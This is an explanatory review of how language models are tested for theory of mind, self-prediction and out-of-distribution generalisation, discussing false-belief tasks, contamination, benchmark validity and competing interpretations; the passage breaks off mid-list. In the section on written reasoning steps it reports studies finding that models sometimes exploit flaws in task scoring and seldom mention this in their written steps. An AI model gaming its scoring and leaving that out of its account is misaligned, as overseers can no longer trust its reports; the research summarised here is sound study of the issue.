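# Theory of mind, calibrated self-prediction and out-of-distribution generalisation as tests of language models

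## What the three kinds of test ask

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The result is a system such as ChatGPT or Claude, which can write code, discuss a novel or solve a mathematical problem. But the training text contains many questions along with their answers, so a correct answer does not show whether the model worked it out or repeated a familiar pattern.

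Theory-of-mind tests, which began as a way to study apes and small children, check whether a model can work out what somebody believes. Self-prediction tests check whether it can forecast its own answers and successes. Tests of out-of-distribution generalisation check whether it still performs well on problems unlike those it learned from. In all three, the experimenter looks for a question that some easier method would get wrong, so that a right answer is evidence of the ability being tested.

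### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" when they asked whether chimpanzees have one. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states, such as beliefs, knowledge and intentions, to itself and others. They called it a "theory" because mental states are not directly observable and can be used to predict behaviour.

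The best-known test is the Sally-Anne story, which psychologists wrote for children in the 1980s. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) gives the standard version. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for the chocolate?

The right answer is the basket. Sally did not see Anne move the chocolate, so she still believes it is where she left it. Four-year-olds tend to answer correctly, while younger children tend to say "the box", where the chocolate really is.

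The story gives Sally a false belief because, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others argued in reply to Premack and Woodruff, reporting the facts and reporting a belief give different answers only when the belief is false. If Anne never touched the chocolate, Sally would look in the basket, and a child could predict this just by knowing where the chocolate is, without any idea of what Sally believes.

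Bloom and German point out that the Sally-Anne task also requires a child to follow two characters, remember both hiding places and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Three-year-olds also fail a version that doesn't involve beliefs, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. So a wrong answer to the Sally-Anne question may have nothing to do with beliefs. Bloom and German conclude that passing the task is informative but failing it may not be.

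Experimenters can make the task harder by nesting one belief inside another. The question about Sally concerns a first-order belief, her belief about the chocolate. If Sally watches through a window as Anne moves the chocolate, and Anne doesn't notice her, Anne will expect Sally to look in the basket, because Anne thinks that Sally thinks the chocolate is still there. This is a second-order belief. The chocolate is in the box and Sally knows it, so a model that tracks only the facts or only Sally's belief will give the wrong answer. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, define the order of a task as the number of mental states nested in this way, with a plain thought about the world counting as zero. "Higher-order" means second-order or above.

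### Self-prediction

A self-prediction is a model's forecast about itself, and it comes in two kinds. For a *success forecast*, the experimenter asks the model how likely it is to solve a task, and the model gives a probability before attempting it. Experimenters collect many forecasts because a single result is almost no evidence of whether a forecast of 70% was accurate. Forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that the model solves 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance of solving. A model that solves 70% of its tasks overall could achieve this by always answering "70%", but that would not help anyone decide which tasks to give it. Experimenters therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate the tasks the model will solve from those it will fail.

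In a *behaviour forecast*, the model predicts something about what it will say, for example by answering "If asked this, what would the second letter of your answer be?" Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) built a set of such questions in *Looking Inward*. In one, the model completes "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd", so the correct forecast is "i". The experimenters get the actual completion in a separate conversation, with random sampling turned off, and compare it with the forecast. Other questions are about whether the model would give an odd or an even number, or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money.

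The experimenter asks for the second letter because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the words "if asked this" and simply complete the sentence. Its answer would then be correct even though it had not forecast anything. To name the second letter, the model has to work out a completion and identify one of its letters without writing the completion down. Binder and colleagues also barred the model from writing out intermediate steps, which would have let it produce the completion first and then inspect it. A further comparison with other models is needed to tell whether a correct forecast shows privileged access, meaning information that a model has about itself and that an outside observer with the same data lacks.

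### Problems unlike the training data

A model's training distribution is the range of problems and texts it learned from and the relative frequency of each kind. Frequency matters because the training data may include one kind of problem a million times and another kind twice. A problem is out-of-distribution if it differs from the training distribution in some stated respect, such as content, structure, length or format.

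The words "in some stated respect" matter most because every new problem resembles the training text in some ways and differs from it in others. A sum of two forty-digit numbers, for example, may be new in its length but ordinary in its format. If a paper calls the sum out-of-distribution without saying how, readers can't tell what was new to the model.

Researchers who train their own small models can state exactly how the test data differ from the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model trained only on *TinyStories*, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typing errors. The researchers then gave the model stories with misspelt words. These errors were new to it, and the researchers could set the size of the change by choosing how many words to misspell. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*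 (2026) describes a sharper design, in which the researchers associated certain tokens with certain roles throughout training and then swapped the roles in the test. The swap would cause a model that had learned the association to answer wrongly, but would not affect one that had learned the underlying rule. Models with a small vocabulary failed the swapped test if the association had held without exception in training, while models with a larger vocabulary passed however strong the association had been.

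Nobody outside the company can do this with a leading commercial model, because developers seldom disclose what their training data contain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, argues that this makes it hard to state which problems the training data cover, and that a model can look robust merely because a benchmark (a standard set of test items with a scoring rule) resembles those data. The problem is common enough that *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of natural language processing, includes "assumed shift" as a category of difference between test data and training data.

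What remains is to estimate how familiar a problem is. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) uses programming tasks in obscure programming languages and takes the same models' results in mainstream languages as the point of comparison. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, sort chess positions into three grades:

- Within-distribution positions occur at least 1,000 times in a public database of master games.
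- Near-distribution positions arise from ten random moves by each side and do not occur in the database, though they still look like chess.
- Out-of-distribution positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side scattered on random squares, which gives boards that would hardly ever come up in a game.

The rules of chess are the same in all three. Pleiss and colleagues then divide a model's average result on unfamiliar positions by its average result on familiar ones. A ratio close to 1 means that the model performs about equally well on both, provided that it does better than chance on the familiar positions. The method assumes that positions common in the database were also common in the training text. This is very likely for famous openings, which are widely discussed in books and forums, but it is still an inference.

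### Memorisation, pattern matching and reasoning

"Reasoning" and "pattern matching" have no agreed definitions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers, offers workable ones.

*Memorisation* is the ability to reproduce a previously seen sequence of tokens almost exactly. It fails when the wording changes more than slightly. For example, a multiple-choice question might ask for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and a person who had never seen the term could not derive it.

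*Pattern matching* is answering from learned associations. It still works when a question is paraphrased or slightly changed, but it involves no step-by-step search. Nwadike and colleagues call this "comprehension", though it requires little understanding. In their example, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include a race track, the desert and "populated areas". A model can choose the last of these just by associating "people" with "populated".

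*Reasoning*, in their account, is a search for intermediate steps that connect the question to the answer. Starting from a problem x, the solver produces a state s₁, then s₂ from s₁, and so on, and stops at the first state that meets some condition for being finished. This is a search because both the next step and the moment to stop depend on what the solver has found so far. A recipe that always applies the same three operations in the same order has several steps but involves no search. Their example is a study of a special education programme for small children, which concludes that the programme would help every child. The solver has to find the flaw by trying each option against the argument until one fits. The option that fits is that many of the children had already received some other education.

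These labels describe a problem *for a particular solver*. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type and another that has seen ten thousand. To reach the same answer to the next such problem, the first model may have to search, while the second may need only a practised response.

The boundary between pattern matching and reasoning is also disputed. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) draws the usual contrast between pattern matching, which retrieves responses by surface features, and flexible reasoning. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) argue that this contrast gives people too much credit. They gave short everyday scenarios to human participants and 46 language models. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, both groups correctly say that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table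 when Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets colder, but both groups often miss this. Many participants repeated their errors when they saw the question again. On this evidence, a model's failure after a small change in wording does not by itself show that the model lacks something people have. Studdiford and Lupyan think pattern matching is the normal way neural networks solve problems, and that much everyday human reasoning works the same way. They grant that uneven performance could also reflect an abstract ability that appears only some of the time. Their results may well not extend from everyday scenarios to tasks such as long proofs.

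Authors define even "memorisation" differently. Pleiss and colleagues use it for good performance on familiar problems, whatever the cause, while Nwadike and colleagues use it only for near-exact recall.

Because reasoning is defined here as search, it matters whether a model writes out its work. A model computes each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot take extra steps within that pass when a problem is hard. It can take them by writing down an intermediate result, reading it back and continuing. A model writes out intermediate steps before it answers in *thinking mode* and answers at once in *non-thinking mode*. Developers train models for thinking mode by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct outputs.

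Running the same model in both modes shows what the written steps contribute, but this is not always possible. Claude was the only model de Haan and colleagues tested whose thinking they could switch off entirely. The written steps also don't always show how the model reached its answer. Some companies display only a summary of them, and a model can write a plausible explanation that had little influence on the result. Nwadike and colleagues suggest checking for this by altering a step that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes.

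### Contamination, shortcuts and construct validity

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It is an obvious worry with the Sally-Anne story, because researchers have reprinted and discussed it for about forty years. Keller and Eisenmann report that critics raised it against a 2024 comparison by Strachan and colleagues, which took many of its theory-of-mind tasks from earlier publications. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist who tested models in the same period, had forty new stories written by an assistant who did not know what he hoped to find. New stories do not remove the problem altogether. Nwadike and colleagues describe a milder form, "task contamination", in which the training data contain many examples of the same type of task but not the test items themselves. The model has then had practice that the experimenter did not account for.

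A shortcut is a cue that lets a system give the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) illustrates this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks into a mirror. Touching the forehead rather than the reflection counts as a sign of self-recognition. An engineer could build a robot that passes by raising its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot, but nobody would conclude that the robot recognises itself.

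Each of the tests described above closes at least one shortcut, and each can leave another open.

| Test | Easier route that it closes | Easier route that can stay open |
|---|---|---|
| False-belief question | Reporting where the object really is | Assuming that anyone who missed the change will be wrong |
| Success forecast, scored for discrimination | Giving the same probability every time | Judging how hard the task would be for any model |
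| Behaviour forecast | Answering the question itself | Guessing the most common response |
| Out-of-distribution problem | Recalling a known answer | Copying the solution of a similar problem |

Children may take the remaining route in the false-belief row. With only two hiding places, a child can reason that Sally did not see the move, so she will get it wrong and pick the empty one. This gives the answer "the basket" without any grasp of what Sally believes. The rule fails when Sally's belief is true. In the experiments in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, four-year-olds did well on standard false-belief stories but no better than chance on true-belief ones, as they would if they used this rule. Confusing questions might also explain the result, since it is strange to be asked where someone will look for a thing that is where she thinks it is. Either way, experimenters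 can add true-belief stories to detect a solver that relies on the rule.

Behaviour forecasts need a similar precaution. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, forecasting "even" for every sequence will be right 80% of the time. Binder and colleagues count a model as failing unless it beats this baseline. A more general remedy is controlled variation. The experimenter changes one known feature of an item, for instance by replacing the chocolate with a set of keys, but keeps the required ability the same. A solver with that ability should do equally well after the change.

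All these precautions serve construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology. According to *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, a review of that field's classic tests, most of them do not require the participant to represent another person's mental state. De Haan and colleagues adopt two conditions for a valid theory-of-mind task: the mental state must differ from the solver's own, and no easier process can explain success.

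Tests for language models can also fail to measure what they are meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed. Poor validity can make a model look worse as well as better. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, so a model could lose marks for getting the format wrong even if it had the ability being tested.

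Even a test without these flaws leaves open what it means to say that a model "has" theory of mind. Hu and colleagues distinguish between giving the same answers as people and reaching them by the same computation. They compare this with multiplication. A program that looks up every product in a stored table gives the right answers, which is enough to show that it can multiply but not that it has learned the method people use.

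## Three views of what the scores mean

Researchers can agree on a model's score and still disagree about what it shows. On the *behavioural view*, a model that keeps giving right answers to new questions has the ability, because having an ability means succeeding consistently. On the *sceptical view*, language models match patterns, and the burden of proof falls on anyone who credits them with more. On the *measurement view*, current tests cannot settle whether a model has the ability, because researchers have not agreed on what the tests should measure or shown that the tests measure it. Most of the published argument is about theory of mind, though much of it applies equally to self-prediction and unfamiliar problems.

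### The behavioural view: consistent success is the ability

Kosinski (2023) argues in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* that a model could acquire theory of mind without anybody designing it to. Human writing is full of people who believe different things, so a program that kept track of who believes what would predict the next word better. To sensibly continue a story containing the sentence "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy," it helps to know that Floriane may not think this and that Akasha may be unhappy. Other abilities have arisen as by-products of training. Networks trained to process images learned to count, and language models learned arithmetic without anyone planning it. In people, theory of mind correlates strongly with language ability, and those with minimal exposure to language develop theory of mind late.

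If this is right, Kosinski can accept false-belief stories in the training data, which a critic would see as leaked answers. He thinks a model would develop the ability by reading about mistaken people, as a child would. He only has to rule out that the model recalls particular endings. To do this, he pairs each false-belief story with three versions in which the character's belief is true, adds reversed copies of all four, and counts a task as solved only if the model answers all 16 questions correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of his tasks by this standard.

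Keller and Eisenmann reject the common objection that a program trained only to predict the next word must be doing something shallow. They argue that a simple goal can produce complicated means. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet animals defend territories and form social bonds. This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that a given model has theory of mind, because training could lead a model to use a superficial cue instead of tracking beliefs if the cue predicted the text equally well.

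The behavioural view also needs a step from acting as if one has a skill to having it. De Haan and colleagues explicitly treat the two as the same thing for an AI system and set aside whether the system has any experiences. They follow the mathematician Alan Turing, who pointed out that we cannot observe other people's thinking directly either, so we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Their standard still requires more than passing one famous test, because they accept that a critic can deny a model the skill if its responses show the deficiency.

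The philosopher John Searle rejected this step. He imagined an English speaker in a room who answers Chinese messages by following written instructions. The answers look fluent from outside, but the person understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. Kosinski agrees about the room and disagrees about the conclusion. His argument goes roughly as follows:

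1. Take the brain of a Chinese speaker and replace every neuron with a tiny room, whose operator follows instructions that reproduce that neuron's behaviour exactly.
2. No operator understands Chinese, but no neuron did either. The replica as a whole should get the same credit as the original brain, including credit for theory of mind.
3. Now build up to this replica from a single room. On the way, there will be a network of a few million rooms that has learned to predict the next word of Chinese texts.
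4. One room has no theory of mind and the full replica does, so theory of mind must appear somewhere in between.

Kosinski leaves it to the reader to decide whether current models have reached that point. The argument works against anyone who thinks that no arrangement of simple parts could understand anything, but it gives the behavioural view less support than it seems to. The replica deserves credit because it copies the organisation of a brain neuron by neuron, which a language model does not do, even if it gives good answers. Kosinski's wording also became more cautious. In the title of his first preprint, he suggested that theory of mind "may have spontaneously emerged", while in the abstract of the journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), he refers to a "ToM-like ability".

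Anyone who counts successes as evidence of an ability also has to explain the failures. The psychologist Ullman (2023) reported the best-known ones in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, after making small changes to two of Kosinski's stories. In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5's answer was still that she believed the bag was full of chocolate.

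Kosinski first replies that failing some tasks doesn't prove a model can't solve others, just as seeing a few white swans doesn't prove that there are no black ones. This misses the point, because Ullman grants that GPT-3.5 solved the original stories and asks how it did so. Kosinski's better reply is that a model may fail the transparent-bag story because it has a poor grasp of transparency, even if it has no trouble with beliefs. Similarly, some underprivileged children once failed an intelligence-test question because they did not know what a regatta was.

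Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, checked this by changing the story a little at a time. They concluded that models often fail to make the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. According to Keller and Eisenmann, many of the errors disappeared when the story spelled out such inferences.

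Wording can also mislead a model. Hu and colleagues point out that experimenters used to act out these stories for children with dolls or puppets, so a label was just one of many things to look at. In a written story, the writer has chosen to mention the label, and readers assume there is a reason. One published test item describes a hard drive that holds audio files although, "confusingly", its label reads "video files". The word "confusingly" suggests that a character will be confused, but the correct answer requires that she is not. Developers train models to be cooperative, which may make the models read too much into such hints.

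Keller and Eisenmann add that abilities come in degrees and vary among people, so a gap between a model's score and a human score does not show that the model lacks the ability altogether. That seems right, but if defenders can blame every failure on format, distraction or a missing fact, no result could count against their view. Such explanations are useful only if someone tests them, as Pi and colleagues did, by removing the supposed obstacle and seeing whether the errors stop.

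### The sceptical view: presume pattern matching

Ullman recommends starting with a strong presumption that a model has not developed theory of mind. People see faces in clouds and attribute intentions to the wind, and the same tendency could easily make a fluent program look like a mind. He has no objection in principle to a machine having theory of mind, and he thinks that building it in deliberately is more promising than waiting for it to emerge from more text.

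*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a reply to Kosinski, reaches a similar position by drawing on research on animals. Under Morgan's Canon, researchers should explain an animal's behaviour by simpler psychological processes where possible. For language models, the simpler process is association. People with theory of mind wrote the training text and rated the models' answers, so a model might pass the tests by recognising patterns in that text and those ratings. Changing the names and objects in a test would not rule this out. Pang and colleagues accept that models might have theory of mind, but they want tests with "radically different patterns", and they want several kinds of evidence pointing the same way before anyone attributes it to a model.

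However, it isn't obvious which explanation is simpler. A model that has to predict millions of different stories might need fewer resources to learn one general way of tracking beliefs than to store a separate association for each type of story. Nor can we tell which explanation is right just because a model wrongly infers a false belief when the container is transparent. Pang and colleagues suggest that such a model has probably been trained explicitly on false-belief tasks, but Pi and colleagues traced many of these errors to the model failing to infer that the character can see inside.

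#### Should one failure outweigh many successes?

Ullman also argues that outlying failures should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but nobody should conclude that it has learned to multiply. The failure suggests that it memorised a table of answers, because a general method would also have worked on the larger numbers.

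Some invented numbers show why this can be sound. Suppose a solver with the real ability answers 99% of ordinary stories correctly and a pattern matcher 95%. If the answers are independent, twenty successes in a row favour the real ability by a factor of (0.99/0.95)²⁰, or about 2.3. The successes are weak evidence because both kinds of solver usually succeed. Now suppose the solver with the real ability fails on 5% of altered stories and the pattern matcher on 90%. A single failure favours pattern matching by a factor of 0.90/0.05 = 18. Together, the twenty successes and one failure favour pattern matching by about 8 to 1.

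But people also make mistakes on odd items. Most adults who can multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong if they had to do it in their heads in ten seconds. In Studdiford and Lupyan's experiments, people often missed that soup on the table gets colder even when Ali turns on the stove. Hu and colleagues note that people also did worse on alterations like Ullman's, although models did worse still. A failure on an easy item therefore isn't enough to disprove an ability, since by that standard very few people would have theory of mind.

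If people with the real ability fail on 30% of altered stories instead of 5%, a failure favours pattern matching by a factor of only 3. The total is then about 1.3 to 1, which is hardly evidence at all. The argument therefore depends on how often people fail the same items, which researchers have to measure. Hu and colleagues recommend doing so whenever possible rather than assuming that people would get everything right.

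Another answer, from Ullman, is that we don't judge people by the test alone. We have reason to think that children are built differently from language models, and they learn from far less input. His example is a recording that says "have a nice day" whenever a sensor detects someone. Because we know what produced the words, we can ignore the recording without being rude, but not a person who says the same thing. A false-belief task can thus be good evidence about a child and poor evidence about a model. This also answers a dilemma Ullman attributes to Kosinski, that either models have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it in people.

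This position is consistent, but its conclusion depends more on what Ullman believed about models beforehand than on the model's failures. If a person and a model made the same mistake on the same story, only the model would lose credit. Somebody who started with a different presumption would have no reason to agree.

The argument is stronger if it is based on which items a solver fails. A person who gets 213 × 261 wrong will usually get it right with pencil and paper, and makes fewer mistakes with smaller numbers. A solver with a memorised table fails on whatever is missing from the table, however easy it is. So errors that increase with difficulty are compatible with having the ability, while errors that depend on whether an item resembles a famous one, even when the new item is easier, suggest pattern matching. This version of the argument doesn't imply that people who slip up lack theory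 of mind, and it holds people and models to the same standard.

Ullman declined to publish a systematic set of variations because developers could train models on it, and a good score would then not show what the models had learned. Hu and colleagues use the term "training away" for when a developer corrects each failure that critics publish, so that the score rises while the underlying method stays the same. The worry is reasonable for commercial models that change without notice, and Hu and colleagues suggest testing open models whose parameters nobody alters. But a sceptic who dismisses every success as training and accepts every failure as proof holds a position that nothing could refute. Ullman says that one could reasonably remain sceptical even of a model that passed all the variations. If so, changing a sceptic's mind would take evidence about the model's internal workings as well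 as its behaviour.

#### Do written steps only look like reasoning?

Sceptics argue that models may only be matching patterns even when they write out steps in thinking mode, because the training text contains a great many worked solutions from which a model can learn to imitate the form of reasoning. Some have called the result a "mirage", which can mean either that the written steps do not affect the answer, or that they do, but the model copies each step from similar solutions and so goes wrong on unfamiliar problems.

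De Haan and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes exploit a flaw in how a task is scored. In one set of tests, the models seldom mentioned doing this in their written steps, so those steps are not a complete record of what led to the answer. De Haan and colleagues also cite an early study of reinforcement learning, which found that it made models more efficient at reaching answers the original model could already reach, but did not give them new kinds of reasoning.

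Neither finding shows that the steps play no part in producing the answer. An incomplete record may still contain steps that the answer depends on. And if reasoning is a search for intermediate steps, as Nwadike and colleagues define it, a solver can reason with moves it learned from others, as mathematics students routinely do. Experiments can test the claim about copying more directly than the others, by giving models problems whose solutions do not resemble anything in the training data.

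### The measurement view: the tests cannot decide

Hu and colleagues think the two sides are often answering different questions. Suppose a person sees an action A and infers a mental state M, using a process f, so that f(A) = M. A model reads about the same action and infers M′, using its own process f′. One question is whether the model matches people's answers (M′ = M), and the other is whether it matches their computation (f′ = f).

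"The model has theory of mind" can then mean any of three things, each stronger than the one before:

- The model's answers match people's answers.
- The model also uses the same computation as people.
- That computation is also a theory in the proper sense: a general account of how beliefs and desires cause actions, which the solver runs backwards from an action to the beliefs behind it.

Most of the evidence for theory of mind in models supports the weakest claim. It is compatible with the evidence against, most of which comes from stories that researchers altered to show that the model's method is not the human one. In 2023 Ullman, who wrote this analysis with two co-authors, answered the question of whether theory of mind had emerged in language models with "Probably not". By 2025 he and his co-authors thought the answer depended on the definition.

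Hu and colleagues would rather study the computation behind theory of mind than the behaviours it makes possible, because a list of those behaviours would never end. But psychologists have not agreed on what this computation is in humans. People may reason from a theory, imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or respond directly to visible cues. Even if we had a complete description of a model's computation, there would be no agreed description of the human one to compare it with.

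Requiring a model to use the human method also seems too strict. A pocket calculator multiplies, though not in the way schoolchildren do. It differs from a memorised table because its procedure works for any two numbers that fit on the display. For many purposes, it is enough to ask whether a model has a general procedure for working out what someone believes, even if people use a different one.

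#### What the benchmarks measure

Even when researchers agree on a definition, a test may measure something else. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, shows that researchers seldom check for this. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model narrowed them to 522, and experts chose the final 445.

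Besides the contested definitions and missing evidence of validity, Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. About a third compared models with a human baseline, and a similar share compared the new benchmark with others for the same ability. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Around 12% took all their items from easily available data, which can make scores misleading. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on its questions will not predict how the model does with harder numbers.

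The percentages are approximate. Agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a measure of school mathematics. The problem arises when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general. Similarly, a false-belief score may be a good measure of success on false-belief stories but a poor measure of theory of mind.

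Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the validity of 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

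BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be better at everything, which would make rankings similar even if the benchmarks measured different abilities. This weakens both their conclusion about reasoning and knowledge and one of Kosinski's arguments. He found a correlation of 0.98 between models' scores on his two kinds of false-belief task and took it as a sign of a single underlying factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs. But his eleven models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, which differ greatly in general ability, and that difference could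 produce the correlation, just as shoe size and reading skill correlate among children of different ages because both increase as children grow.

Psychologists have similar doubts about what false-belief scores mean in people. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, note that in humans these scores correlate poorly with other measures of the same ability and predict little else. Some researchers doubt that theory of mind is a single thing. Rivière and colleagues use the task only to measure whether answers change with what a character knows. They then examine models at successive stages of training to see whether more basic abilities, such as keeping track of where an object is, appear first.

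The measurement view is most convincing when it is applied to both successes and failures. If a test is too flawed for a success to show theory of mind, a failure on it cannot show that theory of mind is absent. Better tests might still settle the question, and Hu and colleagues and Bean and colleagues both recommend ways to build them, including separate checks on the other skills a task requires.

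### Five questions that divide the views

The three views lead to different expectations about experimental results, which matter because arguments alone do not settle the dispute. One difference is whether a model that correctly says what somebody believes will also act accordingly. Hu and colleagues report that some earlier models did not. Kosinski and Ullman wrote about theory of mind, not self-prediction, so applying their reasoning to self-prediction is an extrapolation.

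| Question | Behavioural view | Sceptical view | Measurement view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do right answers survive changes to the story? | Mostly, and the remaining errors stop once the story supplies a missing fact or drops a distraction | Not when the change breaks a familiar pattern, unless developers have trained the model on similar changes | It depends on what else the change demands, so people should take the same items |
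| Do the beliefs a model describes guide its actions? | Yes, in general, since an ability should show in use | Often not, since describing a belief and acting on it may rely on different patterns | Possibly not, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other |
| What computes the answer? | Any process that works reliably on new items is good enough | Associations with words and familiar story types | Scores cannot show this, so researchers have to examine the model's internal workings |
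| Do self-forecasts use inside information? | Perhaps, but forecasts that stay accurate on new tasks count as self-knowledge in practice | No, they rely on general knowledge of which questions are hard and which answers are common | Accuracy cannot show this without a comparison with an outside observer who has the same data |
| Does the ability reach new problems? | Yes, to a degree that increases as models improve | Only as far as the problems resemble the training data | Nobody can say until researchers specify in what respect the problems are new |

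## Whether theory-of-mind answers survive changes to the story

Language models began to pass written false-belief tests around the end of 2022, and within months critics had found small changes to the stories that made the models fail. Models from 2025 get most of the altered stories right. They still fail a few, but some of those may have no single right answer, and people get some altered stories wrong too.

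### The early successes

Half of Kosinski's 40 tasks were unexpected-transfer stories, like the Sally-Anne story, in which somebody moves an object while the main character is away. The other half were unexpected-contents stories, like the one about Sam and the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". After each story, Kosinski had the model complete one sentence about the facts, such as what Sam finds when she opens the bag, and one about the character's belief, such as what Sam tells a friend she has found.

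Each true-belief version removes a cause of Sam's mistake. She looks inside the bag before she reads the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her that the bag has popcorn in it and she believes the cousin. The reversed copies swap popcorn and chocolate throughout. Kosinski's scoring rule requires all 16 sentences of a task to be right, which someone choosing between "popcorn" and "chocolate" by tossing a coin would manage about once in 65,000 attempts. Under this rule, a solver that got 98% of the sentences right, with errors scattered at random, would solve only about 72% of the tasks (0.98¹⁶).

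GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which Kosinski compares to the performance of six-year-olds, based on averages from 178 earlier studies of children. Those studies typically scored children more leniently, so the comparison probably understates how well GPT-4 did. Adding the true-belief versions had a larger effect on an older model, GPT-3-davinci-003. It solved 90% of the tasks in Kosinski's first version, 60% after he revised the stories on his reviewers' advice, and 20% once he added the true-belief versions. The last drop is consistent with the model often assuming that the character was wrong. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75% over both changes.

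In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Meta's open model LLaMA2-70B and 250 people five tests, covering false beliefs, hints, irony, faux pas and "strange stories" about such things as lies and misunderstandings. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats, and the researchers added new items to the published ones. People and models were almost perfect on false beliefs. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and strange stories, but clearly worse on faux pas.

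In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 tended to reply that the story left this unclear. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker did know. So GPT-4 had either failed to infer that Lisa didn't know, inferred it as only one of several equally likely possibilities, or inferred that it was the most likely explanation but not given it as a definite answer.

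To find out which, Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 answered every item correctly, which suggests that caution had caused its low score. But the right answer was always "didn't know", so a model that always assumed ignorance would also have got every item right. The researchers therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker knew, that she didn't, or neither. GPT-4's answers changed with the version, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B, which had beaten people on the original test, gave much the same answers whether the remark suggested knowledge or was neutral. GPT-4 was therefore better at judging what the speaker knew than its original score had suggested, and LLaMA2-70B was worse.

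Models also did well on questions about beliefs about beliefs. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM, which both reached adult or near-adult level, according to de Haan and colleagues' summary. De Haan and colleagues found similar results when they tested newer models on questions of up to the fifth order. The models made mistakes on third-order questions but none on fourth- or fifth-order ones, so the depth of nesting did not cause the mistakes.

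### The transparent bag

Ullman altered Kosinski's stories in February 2023, when GPT-3.5 was the strongest model in Kosinski's study. Asked to complete "She believes that the bag is full of" in the original story about Sam, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%. Ullman then removed the sentence about Sam not being able to see inside and added that the bag was made of transparent plastic, "so you can see what is inside". A reader can work out the new answer in four steps:

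1. The bag is transparent, so its contents are visible.
2. Sam reads the label, so she is looking at the bag.
3. She therefore sees the popcorn and recognises it.
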